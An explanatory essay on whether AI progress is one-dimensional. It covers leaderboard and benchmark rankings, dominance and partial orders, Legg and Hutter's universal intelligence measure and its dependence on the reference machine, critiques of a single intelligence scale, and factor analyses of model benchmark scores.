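# Is AI progress one-dimensional? Single scales, capability profiles and the ranking of AI developers

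## Rankings, capability profiles and when one system beats another

In November 2026, Anthropic's language model Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first of 74 models on an index of test results, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. On 22 November, it ranked eighth on Arena's leaderboard, which is based on users' votes, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first (Arena, 2026).

A language model is a program that answers requests in text and, increasingly, carries out long tasks on a computer. People describe these models as smarter or weaker, and their developers as ahead or behind, as if they all had a place on a single scale. Whether such a scale exists depends partly on facts about the models and partly on what "ahead" means.

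The two rankings rest on different methods. Arena users see two anonymous answers to the same request and vote for the better one, and Arena turns millions of these votes into chess-style ratings. Gemini 4 Carbon had 1,527 points and Fable 5.2 had 1,502. Under the usual chess formula, a 25-point gap means that voters prefer the higher-rated model about 54% of the time. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news site's weekly digest of Arena's leaderboards, lists margins of error of 10 and 8 points, so the difference is small but probably real.

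Differences in method do not fully explain why rankings differ, though, because the order changes with the kind of work even when one organisation does all the measuring. Arena also keeps a board for web development, where Fable 5.2 led with 1,822 points to Gemini 4 Carbon's 1,769. On its board for agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with tools, Fable 5.2 scored 27.4% and Gemini 4 Carbon 16.1%.

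### Benchmarks, saturation and composite indices

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which testers use to compare AI systems. FrontierCode 2.0, for example, consists of 132 programming tasks in real open-source projects. A model's score depends on whether the project's maintainer would accept its change, and an attempt that fails any essential check scores zero. On Arena's leaderboard, users bring their own requests and vote on the answers, so it is not a benchmark in this sense. TechCentral (2026), a South African news site, points out that voters reward answers they like, which may be wrong, and that benchmark questions can leak into models' training data.

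Benchmarks also become saturated, meaning the best systems score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. Epoch AI, a research organisation, plots scores on each benchmark against general capability and gets an S-shaped curve. The curve is flat near 0% and 100%, where models of quite different strength get almost the same score. In September 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, so a better model could gain at most two points.

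One remedy is to drop the easy questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) did this with CritPt v2, a set of 70 physics research problems, by dropping the 30 that seven leading models had solved on all five attempts. On the remaining 40, GPT-6 Astra scored 72% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61%. Had both models also solved all 30 easy problems, they would have scored about 84% and 78% on the full set, a gap of six points instead of eleven.

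A composite index is one number computed from a system's scores on several benchmarks. Artificial Analysis computes its Intelligence Index as a weighted average of nine benchmarks. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking* gives a quarter of the weight each to office work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. Epoch AI instead computes its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) with a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each AI model together, from whatever scores exist, provided that an AI model has at least four. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI while being very capable in its own field.

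The two indices can also disagree. In late November the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra matched Fable 5.2 on the ECI. Fable 5.2 was still ahead on the Intelligence Index, but only at its most expensive setting. At the next setting down, the leading models tied at 62.

### Models, systems and developers

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards successful outputs, making whatever led to them more likely. OpenAI lists the two as separate efforts in its account of GPT-6 Astra. Pretraining works on everything in the text at once, but in reinforcement learning the developer chooses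 which tasks to reward, so two developers can choose differently and produce models with different strengths.

Training produces a model, but people test and use a system, which consists of the model, its instructions, its tools and the software that runs it. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with an adapter that rival developers cannot use and 62.7% with the benchmark's neutral software. Figures quoted by thezvi put its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, at 100% and 70.3%. The newer version scored about eight points higher than its predecessor on the neutral software, and about thirty points higher with the adapter than without it.

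Effort is another part of the system. Most leading models have a setting for how long they work on a problem before they answer. Artificial Analysis scored Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 on its index with the highest setting and at 35 with the lowest, which cost a tenth as much. At the lowest setting, Opus was one point below Claude Haiku 5.5, a much weaker model, at full effort. Opus is better than Haiku when both use equal settings, but it may not be at the settings people actually use.

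Finally, a ranking of models does not establish what it takes for a developer to "lead", because a developer has many models. In October 2026, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 led three of the nine benchmarks in the Intelligence Index, and the company's cheaper Claude Sonnet 5.5 led a fourth. Anthropic therefore led four benchmarks, although no single model did. Other companies lead outside text. When TechCentral compared AI products in July 2026, ByteDance of China had the best-rated video generator with sound, and Suno led in music.

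### When one system dominates another

A capability profile is the list of a system's scores or abilities, one for each kind of task. Suppose that three systems take three tests:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 70 | 60 |
| B | 80 | 65 | 55 |
| C | 70 | 85 | 50 |

One system dominates another if it is at least as good on every task and better on at least one. A dominates B because it beats B on every test. Neither A nor C dominates the other, because A is better on tests 1 and 3 and C is better on test 2. B and C don't dominate each other either. To choose between A and C, somebody has to judge how much test 2 matters, which the scores don't show.

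Mathematicians call a ranking a total order if it settles every pair, and a partial order if it leaves some pairs open. Dominance gives a partial order. An open pair is different from a tie. Suppose A beats B on everything, but dominance doesn't settle how C ranks against either of them. If open pairs were ties, A would tie with C and C would tie with B, so A would also tie with B, which contradicts A beating B.

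Dominance can't rank every pair of systems, but the rankings it gives don't depend on how the tests are weighted. It uses only the order of the systems on each test, so there is no need to decide whether ten points on test 1 are worth ten points on test 3. Any average that gives every test a positive weight will put A above B, but C's rank depends on the weights.

The launch of Fable 5.2 produced a real case with exactly this pattern. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* gave these scores, in per cent:

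| Benchmark | Fable 5.2 / Mythos 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE v2 (coding) | 69.9 | 65.5 | 61.2 |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 51.4 | 41.4 | 53.9 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 (research tasks) | 74.6 | 68.1 | 64.8 |

Anthropic's model is A, GPT-6 Astra is B and Gemini 4 Carbon is C. The science score belongs to Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with different safeguards. Anthropic's model dominates GPT-6 Astra on these three benchmarks, but the scores don't determine how Gemini 4 Carbon ranks against either of them.

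One system dominates another only relative to a list of tests. Adding tests can end that dominance but can't restore it, because a single win by the weaker system is enough to end it. New models can also end a system's dominance. Later in November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, and neither it nor Fable 5.2 dominates the other. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* put Astra 5.5 points ahead of Fable on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work, and reported more than double Fable's pass rate on a set of legal assignments. Fable stayed well ahead of Astra on Arena's web development and agent boards.

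Cost can be added to the list. Arena plots its text ratings against the cost of a typical task for the 112 models on which it has enough data, and marks the Pareto frontier, the set of models that no other model beats on both counts. Ten models were on it in late November, from Gemini 4 Carbon at 1,527 points down to a small IBM model, Granite 4.1 8B, at 1,305. Fable 5.2 was not on it, because it had a lower rating than Gemini 4 Carbon and cost 24 cents a task, compared with Gemini's 5 cents. Gemini 4 Carbon therefore dominates Fable 5.2 when the list includes only chat rating and cost.

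### Why correlation between tests matters

If results on different tests were independent, two systems picked at random would each have an even chance of winning any given test, leaving ties aside. Each would have a (1/2)^n chance of winning all *n* tests, so the chance that one dominates the other would be 2 × (1/2)^n, or 2^(1−n). That is 25% for three tests and about 0.2% for ten, so with ten tests almost every pair would be open, with each system winning at least one test.

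The chance that one of two systems dominates the other depends heavily on how correlated the test scores are. If every test put the systems in the same order, one system in any pair would dominate the other. The table below gives the cases in between, assuming that scores on each test follow a bell curve and that every pair of tests has the same correlation (0 means no relation, 1 a perfect one).

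| Correlation between tests | Chance of dominance, 3 tests | Chance of dominance, 10 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 18% |
| 0.8 | 69% | 46% |

With ten tests, a correlation of 0.5 between scores makes dominance, where one system beats another on every test, about ninety times as common as it would be if the scores were uncorrelated. But even at 0.8, which most people would call a strong correlation, neither system dominates in more than half of all pairs, so closely correlated scores can still fail to put systems in a single order.

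These figures are for systems drawn at random from the whole range. People mostly want to compare neighbours at the top, where general differences are small and particular ones matter more. The October results from Artificial Analysis fit this. Six different models came first on at least one of the nine benchmarks. One was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which was 12 points behind the leader on the overall index, at 46 to 58. It scored 37% on a set of expert questions on which Opus 5.5 scored 68%, but it had the best result of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line.

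### Three meanings of "one-dimensional"

Someone who calls AI progress one-dimensional may mean any of three things:

- **Single order:** the systems that exist at one date can stand in one order, each at least as good as the next on everything.
- **Single path:** progress over time follows one route, so that every developer's systems pass through the same sequence of profiles.
- **Single cause:** one underlying quantity drives all abilities, and when it rises, they all rise.

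Each of these three claims can be true while the other two are false, but people often treat evidence for one as evidence for the others.

One developer can stay ahead of another even when the two are improving in different ways. Suppose developer X has a system that scores 50 in coding and 50 in medicine, and developer Y has one that scores 40 in both. A year later, X's new system scores 80 in coding and 60 in medicine, while Y's scores 45 and 58. X leads in both areas at both dates, but X has gained mostly in coding and Y mostly in medicine. Y's new system is neither better nor worse overall than X's old one, because it scores lower in coding and higher in medicine. X's lead also need not have a single cause. Coding skill might come from one kind of training and medical skill from another, and X might simply have spent more on both.

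Developers can all follow the same path without falling into a single ranking, because some abilities may get worse along the way. Suppose every developer's models go through a stage in which they get much better at mathematics and somewhat worse at writing, before they recover. A company at that stage is further along than one just short of it, but its models are worse at writing, so neither company is ahead on everything. Several causes could produce such a path if developers always turned to them in the same sequence.

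New models do not always improve on every test. Between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, the score on FrontierSWE v2 rose from 56.3% to 69.9%, but the rating on Arena's text board stayed at 1,502. GPT-6.2 Astra set records in science, but thezvi quotes one team of reviewers, at the media company Every, who found it a step back in writing.

Finally, a single cause can have different effects in different designs. Suppose computing power is the only thing that changes over time, and every ability grows with it. If one developer's design turns computing power mainly into coding skill and another's turns it mainly into medical skill, the same amount might give the first system 80 in coding and 40 in medicine, and the second 40 in coding and 80 in medicine. The two systems are not comparable, and the two developers' scores follow different paths, although one quantity drives all the growth. A general factor,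 the statistician's term for one hidden variable that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests, doesn't guarantee a single ranking either, because the variation it leaves unexplained can make two systems incomparable. To guarantee both a single ranking and a single path, one quantity would have to determine every score exactly, in the same way for every developer, and no score could ever fall as that quantity rose.

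## Whether intelligence can be a single quantity

If each system's intelligence were a single number, any two systems could be compared, and either one would be more intelligent or they would be equal. The most careful attempt to define such a number is by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, computer scientists who both later worked at Google DeepMind. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) reduces experts' definitions to one idea, that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in many different environments, and expresses that idea as a formula.

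### Universal intelligence

An agent, in their sense, is anything that chooses actions, whether a program or a person pressing buttons. An environment is whatever responds to those actions. At each turn the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent picks its next action. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar if the guess is correct. Always guessing one head is the best policy if the coins are fair, but if they are biased, a good agent notices after some rounds and changes its guess.

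The formula for an agent's universal intelligence is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, meaning the rule by which it chooses its next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
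- K(μ) is the environment's complexity: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to run on some particular computer, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of that environment. Each extra bit of program halves it.
- Υ(π), the sum, is the agent's score.

The weights are needed because E is infinite, and equal weights would not add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter based the weights on simplicity because they regard a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence. For example, people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the next, but 58 would be wrong on an IQ test.

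A toy version with two environments shows how the sum works. The first rewards the agent whenever it presses a different button from last time, and the second is chess. One agent is a simple learner that keeps statistics on which recent moves earned rewards, and the other is a chess program. All the numbers are invented, and a real description of chess would be far longer than six bits.

| Environment | Program length | Weight | Learner's reward | Chess program's reward |
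|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating buttons | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Chess | 6 bits | 1/64 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The learner scores 0.8/8 + 0.1/64, or about 0.102, while the chess program scores 0.2/8 + 0.9/64, or about 0.039. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a very basic learning program because it can only play chess.

This definition has several advantages. Unlike an IQ score, which compares a person with a population, Υ doesn't depend on how other agents perform. It covers everything from an agent that acts at random to AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent with the highest possible score. It also doesn't depend on how an agent works inside, so it applies equally to a person and a program, although Legg and Hutter admit that they don't know how well a person would score.

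Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can find K for every environment. Legg and Hutter suggest estimating it by testing an agent in a large sample of simulated environments. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) takes up this approach. Υ still defines an order among agents even though nobody can calculate it, so the difficulty affects testing but not the definition. The weights are a more serious problem.

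### How the order depends on the reference machine

Programming languages differ in what they make easy to express. Suppose the reference machine had a built-in command for chess, so that chess took 3 bits and alternating buttons took 6. The learner's score would fall to 0.025 and the chess program's would rise to about 0.116, reversing their order even though neither agent had changed. With these rewards, the learner scores higher only if the button game has the shorter program.

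Legg and Hutter knew that changing the reference machine could change the order of agents. The weights can change only by a limited factor, because one machine can run another's programs through a translator, so no program grows by more than the translator's length. But a 20-bit translator can change a weight by a factor of about a million, so the order can still change. Legg and Hutter expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents if the reference machine was simple.

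*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of reference machine. For any agent, there is an environment in which its first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. Some reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the weight. On that machine the agent scores at most 0.001, and every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. This applies even to AIXI. The paper also proves that any agent a computer could run, including one that does nothing, can come arbitrarily close to the top score given a suitable reference machine.

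They also show that no agent dominates any other across all computable environments. If two agents ever behave differently, some environment leads them to the first situation where they differ, then rewards one choice forever and the other never. Another environment does the reverse. So when every computable environment counts, agents can't be ranked by performance alone, and their order depends entirely on how the environments are weighted. Even AIXI, which gets the top score, isn't best at everything. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, although Google's driving software would do worse at everything else.

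It is hard to define a "natural" reference machine. This matters because the obvious objection to these results is that their machines are contrived and a natural one would give sensible weights. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural. Researchers have tried to find a privileged set of machines by measuring how easily each simulates the others, but the distribution this method needs does not exist. Another idea is to accept only machines with short translators to and from an ordinary machine, but someone still has to choose the ordinary machine.

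Another objection is that simplicity may be the wrong basis for the weights, however natural the machine. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring intelligence by performance in decisions but rejects weighting by simplicity. The objection has some force, because a hospital choosing a diagnostic system cares about its patients regardless of how short a program could describe them.

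A partial ranking is still possible and useful, though weaker than a single number. One agent would count as more intelligent than another only if it scored higher on every reference machine in some agreed class. Legg and Hutter report that the order of their simplest agents, such as the random one and the basic learner, hardly changes between natural machines, so those agents could still be ranked. Agents with different strengths, like the two in the toy example, could remain unranked.

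### The argument that there is no single order

Some critics reject the whole idea of a scale. They usually criticize a picture in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) that places minds along one line. Animals are at the low end, and the village idiot and Einstein are close together further up, with a lot of empty space above them. The picture suggests that an AI could pass from below the village idiot to above Einstein very quickly.

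In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) called the idea that intelligence falls along a single line a myth. If it did, he argued, zoologists should be able to rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla, and they can't. A squirrel remembers where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, and a calculator beats everyone at arithmetic. Kelly concluded that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase, because there are measures for many kinds of thinking but none for thinking in general.

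More cautiously, the philosopher Vincent Müller wrote in the 2020 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* that Bostrom and the inventor Ray Kurzweil seem to assume that intelligence has one dimension and that intelligent agents are totally ordered. He added that neither discusses intelligence at any length. A thesis of Bostrom's, quoted in the encyclopedia's 2026 revision, supports Müller's point. It treats intelligence and goals as two axes and holds that almost any "level of intelligence" can go with almost any goal, which assumes that intelligence comes in levels.

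*Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, a December 2026 essay on the blog Notes from the Circus, draws on the psychologist Joel Michell, who argued that an attribute is a quantity only if larger amounts of it are made up of smaller ones. Length meets this condition, but IQ doesn't, because its scale has no zero and a score of 140 is not twice a score of 70. The essay also cites Leike and Hutter's results as evidence that even the best formal theory can't produce a scale independent of the measurer's choices.

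Put together, these objections suggest an argument in four steps:

1. Intelligence has many components.
2. The components have no common unit.
3. So there is no single order of intelligent systems.
4. So it is meaningless to call a system "smarter than humans" or a developer "ahead".

Kelly comes closest to holding all four views. Müller says only that Bostrom and Kurzweil haven't defended their assumption, and the essay's objection is about amounts.

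Hardly anyone disputes that intelligence has many components. Legg and Hutter's formula is itself a sum over an infinite list of separate performances. The number of components is less clear, since abilities that always rise and fall together might as well count as one.

The claim about units is right in the sense that no fact about chess or translation determines how much skill in one is worth a given amount of skill in the other. But people can and do choose a unit. Legg and Hutter chose reward. OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence by "economically valuable work", which in effect makes money the unit. Notes from the Circus objects that a translator doesn't become less intelligent when machine translation pushes down the price of translations. That is a good reason to distrust money as a measure of intelligence, though a company deciding what to buy may care about little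 besides money.

The lack of a common unit doesn't by itself rule out a single order, as the essay's own example of the Mohs scale shows. Mineralogists use the scale to rank minerals by which one scratches which. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard. The minerals are in order even though the steps are unequal. Intelligence could likewise fail Michell's test and still allow a ranking.

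The Mohs scale has the advantage of using only one test. With several tests, we can still tell whether one system dominates another without a common unit, but if each does better than the other on some test, their order depends on weights that somebody has chosen. The first two claims therefore support a more modest conclusion, that any complete order depends on chosen weights unless one system in every pair dominates the other.

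The last step of Kelly's argument, that "smarter than humans" is meaningless, is the weakest. He also predicts that no single machine will do everything people do better than they do it. That prediction could turn out to be false, and a machine that proved it false would be smarter than humans in a clear sense, so the phrase does have a meaning.

Kelly bases the prediction on the claim that engineering always involves trade-offs, so a machine that does everything will lose to specialised machines at each task. But trade-offs hold between designs with the same resources. A new laptop can be both lighter and faster than one from 1995 because its technology is better. Similarly, a general system could beat every person at every task even if it lost to a specialised system at each one.

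### Size and fitness

*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage et al., 2017) parodies the argument that machines cannot be more intelligent than humans because intelligence has no single measure. It applies the same reasoning to size. A machine could be larger than a human in height, weight, volume, or the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height. Because there are infinitely many such measures and no agreed one, any machine will be larger than people on some and smaller on others. The parody concludes that machines larger than humans are impossible.

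Cargo ships are larger than people, so the parody's argument must be wrong. It shows that we can often compare things on an attribute that has many dimensions and no official measure. But it doesn't show that intelligence resembles size. Measures of size are related by geometry. For example, a body that doubles in height while keeping its shape and density becomes eight times as heavy. Skill at chess and skill at translation have no such strict relationship.

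Physical fitness is a closer comparison. Sprinting and high jumping are different abilities, but people who are good at one tend to be good at the other, partly because general health and training help with both. Almost everyone would say that an Olympic decathlete is fitter than a typical office worker, but few would try to say whether a marathon runner is fitter than a weightlifter. When abilities are correlated, a rough ranking works well for people whose overall levels are far apart and badly for specialists of similar standing. Whether the same is true of AI systems depends on how strongly their abilities are correlated, which is a statistical question.

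People and AI are hard to compare on a single scale because their capability profiles differ so much. *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI*, a post from 2025, describes asking Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for a text of exactly 269 words and getting 401, though the same model could write computer programs and speak dozens of languages. The post argues that no human has a profile like that, so humans and AI cannot both be placed on a single line.

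A commenter reported that OpenAI's o3 got the word count right, so that example no longer held. Another commenter accepted that AI abilities were uneven but expected AI to go from worse than humans at almost everything to better at almost everything within five years. On that view, a single line is good enough to show the overall trend. The post's author replied that a single scale would be a poor description even if that happened.

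Which of them is right depends on what the line is for. It is a fair way to simplify the claim that AI may end up better than people at nearly everything. But it is misleading about timing, because a line has only one point at which AI passes humans, while real systems passed them at chess decades ago and at other tasks much later or not yet. Bostrom's picture also needs a scale that measures distances as well as order, because it places the village idiot and Einstein close together.

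*Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?*, a blog post that defends Bostrom's picture, argues that it doesn't. Adult humans aren't smarter than chimpanzees in every way, but they can irrigate deserts and wipe out diseases, and chimpanzees survive because humans let them. The abilities at which chimpanzees do better don't affect who controls the world. The post suggests defining artificial general intelligence as the point at which people can no longer find ways in which AI is less capable than they are. AI could still reach that point, though the date may be as hard to identify as the day on which a growing child becomes smarter than a chimpanzee.

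This reply depends on choosing a purpose, which determines which abilities count. Kenny Easwaran helped develop the post's argument but disagreed with part of it. Easwaran expects even very skilled AI systems to keep doing some things that look stupid and are bad for them, with different weaknesses in different systems. They will learn to avoid many of these weaknesses, as people learn to turn on the light before entering a dark room, but a system that attempts something very large will still run into some. If so, AI may never reach the point of having no visible deficiencies, even as it becomes far more powerful than people.

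### Equal or not comparable

Two systems may not be equal even when neither seems better overall. Philosophers of value check for equality with the small-improvement test, which Ruth Chang has done much to develop. If two systems are equal, slightly improving one must make it better than the other. So if the improved system still doesn't seem better, the two were not equal.

In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 was 8.7 percentage points ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon on the coding benchmark FrontierSWE v2, and Gemini was 25 points ahead in Arena's chat rating. A buyer who needs both coding and conversation might be unable to say which model is better overall. If Anthropic released a version of Fable that scored one percentage point higher on the coding benchmark and had the same chat rating, it would clearly be better than the old Fable. Yet most buyers who couldn't choose before would still be unable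 to choose between the new Fable and Gemini. For them the two original models were not equal, because a small improvement to one of two equal models would make it the better one.

The test can also show that two models are equal. If a buyer values each percentage point in coding at exactly 25/8.7, or about 2.9, rating points in chat, the original models are tied for that buyer, and one extra percentage point in coding breaks the tie. Few people have the exact exchange rate that equality requires.

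Failing the test rules out equality, but philosophers disagree about how the two models then compare. The buyer may have an exact exchange rate without knowing it, and more thought or more trials would then produce an answer. "Better overall" may be vague, as John Broome has argued, so that there is no sharp line between being better and not being better. Or the two models may really be incomparable.

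Chang defends a fourth possibility, which she calls parity: two things can be comparable although neither is better and they are not equal. Her argument, applied to the two models, begins with an imaginary version of Gemini that has the same chat rating but scores only 1% in coding. Nearly everyone with a use for both abilities would call Fable better overall, even though it doesn't dominate this weak version. This version's coding score then rises in tiny steps until it matches the real Gemini's. According to Chang, no tiny step could make a comparable pair incomparable, so Fable and the real Gemini must be comparable too. Critics object that the same reasoning would prove, falsely, that a heap of sand remains a heap however many grains are removed one at a time.

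Whoever is right about parity, the example of the weak version of Gemini shows that people can compare some pairs of systems that dominance can't rank. They can judge that a very large advantage in one ability outweighs a small disadvantage in another without an exact exchange rate between the two. When systems are as closely matched as Fable and the real Gemini, an extra point on one benchmark usually doesn't settle which is better.

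## Why benchmark scores rise and fall together

How well a single scale can rank AI systems depends on how closely their abilities are correlated. Psychologists have studied such correlations in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman found that people who did well on one kind of mental test tended to do well on the others. Spearman proposed that one hidden variable, *g* or general intelligence, influenced all the scores. Krakauer reports in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) that one such variable typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores. Researchers now apply the same methods to AI models' benchmark scores.

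### From correlations to a general factor

The analysis starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. It then puts the benchmarks on a common scale by subtracting each one's mean score and dividing by its standard deviation, which gives every column a variance of 1. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Next, the analysis computes the correlation between every pair of columns.

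Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models, called the first principal component. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise larger weights would always give a larger variance. Suppose there are four benchmarks, each with a variance of 1, and every pair has a correlation of 0.6. The total variance is 4. The first component gives all four benchmarks the same weight, and its variance is 1 + 3 × 0.6 = 2.8, or 70% of the total. Three further components, uncorrelated with the first and with one another, have 10% each. If the four benchmarks were unrelated, each component would have 25% of the variance, so a first component with 30% would be unremarkable. With a hundred benchmarks it would be impressive, because each component would have only 1% if they were unrelated.

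Factor analysis begins with a theory of how the scores come about. In the simplest version, each standardised score has two parts:

score = loading × factor + remainder

The factor is a hidden variable that affects every benchmark, and a benchmark's loading is the strength of that effect. The remainder is the part of the score due to luck and to skills specific to that benchmark. If the remainders are unrelated, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. Three benchmarks with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 would have correlations of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. The loadings can also be calculated from the correlations. For example, 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 is 0.81, the square of the first loading. Some set of loadings will nearly always fit the correlations among three benchmarks. When there are four or more, the correlations must also be consistent with one another, so the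 data can contradict the theory.

In the example with four benchmarks, each loading would be about 0.77, the square root of 0.6, and the factor would account for 60% of the variance. Principal component analysis gave 70% for the same data because it divides up all the variance, including the remainders. Percentages from the two methods therefore can't be compared directly.

Even random numbers produce a largest component, so researchers need a rule for how many components to count. A common one is parallel analysis, which shuffles each benchmark's scores among the models to destroy any real correlation, and repeats this thousands of times. A component counts only if it is larger than the corresponding component in nearly all the shuffled tables. Krakauer did this for 19 models on five benchmarks. The first component had a variance of 4.50 out of a possible 5, while 95% of the shuffled tables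 gave less than 2.06. The second had a variance of only 0.35, well below its threshold of 1.48.

### One capability number as an equation

The Epoch Capabilities Index goes a step further and specifies how a single number produces every score. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the equation:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

- C is the model's capability, which Epoch AI publishes as its ECI.
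- D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.
- α is the benchmark's steepness, or how quickly expected scores change around that point.
- σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1, which gives the curve its S shape.

The equation comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same estimated difficulty, 145.4, but WeirdML has a steepness of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a steepness of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 should score σ(0.21 × (150 − 145.4)) = σ(0.966), or 72%, on ARC-AGI and 59% on WeirdML. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 25% on ARC-AGI and 39% on WeirdML.

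The stronger model has the higher expected score on both benchmarks, and the same holds for every benchmark in the index, because every steepness is positive and a larger C therefore always raises the expected score. Apart from noise, the equation implies that a model that does better than another on one benchmark does better on all of them, which is the single-order claim.

A single capability value, C, can fit a model's real scores poorly. Suppose a model scores 72% on ARC-AGI but only 39% on WeirdML. The first score implies a capability of about 150 and the second about 140. If each benchmark's difficulty and steepness are fixed, the value of C that minimises the squared errors is about 148.3, which predicts 65% on ARC-AGI and 56% on WeirdML. The model did 7 points better than predicted on ARC-AGI and 17 points worse on WeirdML. These differences are called residuals, and a specialised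 model has large ones.

Epoch AI estimates C, D and α together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fitted the original version to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations. If two models were tested on different benchmarks, the scores of other models tested on both show which benchmark is harder, so the two models can still be compared. The data don't determine the scale's zero point or unit. For example, adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI now fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

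According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the current index uses 41 benchmarks and a Bayesian method that gives a range of plausible values for each model. The method allows scores to vary around the prediction, more widely on some benchmarks than on others. It does not use release dates or computing power.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't fully capture what a model can do, and say they chose it for simplicity. Predictions based on it still accounted for 81% of the variance, on average, on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. The exceptions followed a pattern in which Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse.

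### How much one dimension accounts for

The simplest evidence comes from comparing benchmarks in pairs. Epoch AI did this with rank correlations, which depend only on how each benchmark orders the models, and found a median of 0.73. It gives the number of benchmarks as 17 in one place and 15 in another. The median was 0.79 for two benchmarks of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds. A model's rank on a mathematics test therefore predicts its rank on a coding test nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test. The individual correlations are rough because some pairs of benchmarks had only a handful of models in common.

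*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) reports a factor analysis of 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks, using data from Artificial Analysis. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance. Every benchmark loaded above 0.76 on it.

Even a factor this strong does not fully determine how models rank on each benchmark. Suppose that scores follow a bell curve and that the factor accounts for 75% of the variance on every benchmark. Any one benchmark will then put two randomly chosen models in the same order as the factor does in five cases out of six.

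The pattern also appears in work that is hard to score. *AGC-Bench* (2026) compared 83 models in six areas of creativity and found that one factor accounted for 81.5% of the variance. Leaving out one area hardly changed that share.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to the scores behind the ECI. The first component accounted for about half the variance, and its weights on the benchmarks were all positive and fairly similar. The lower share may reflect a more varied set of tests, which included operating a computer, playing the game Factorio and answering questions about videos. Epoch AI filled in many missing scores using those of the five most similar models, which could exaggerate any pattern in the known scores.

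The second component only just passed parallel analysis. It had positive weights on tests of agents and negative weights on vision and the hardest mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest all came from OpenAI, so Epoch AI named it "Claudiness". The negative weight on mathematics means that Claude models were worse at it than their general level would suggest, not that they were bad at it. If the first component has only positive weights, the second must have both positive and negative ones, because the two have to be uncorrelated.

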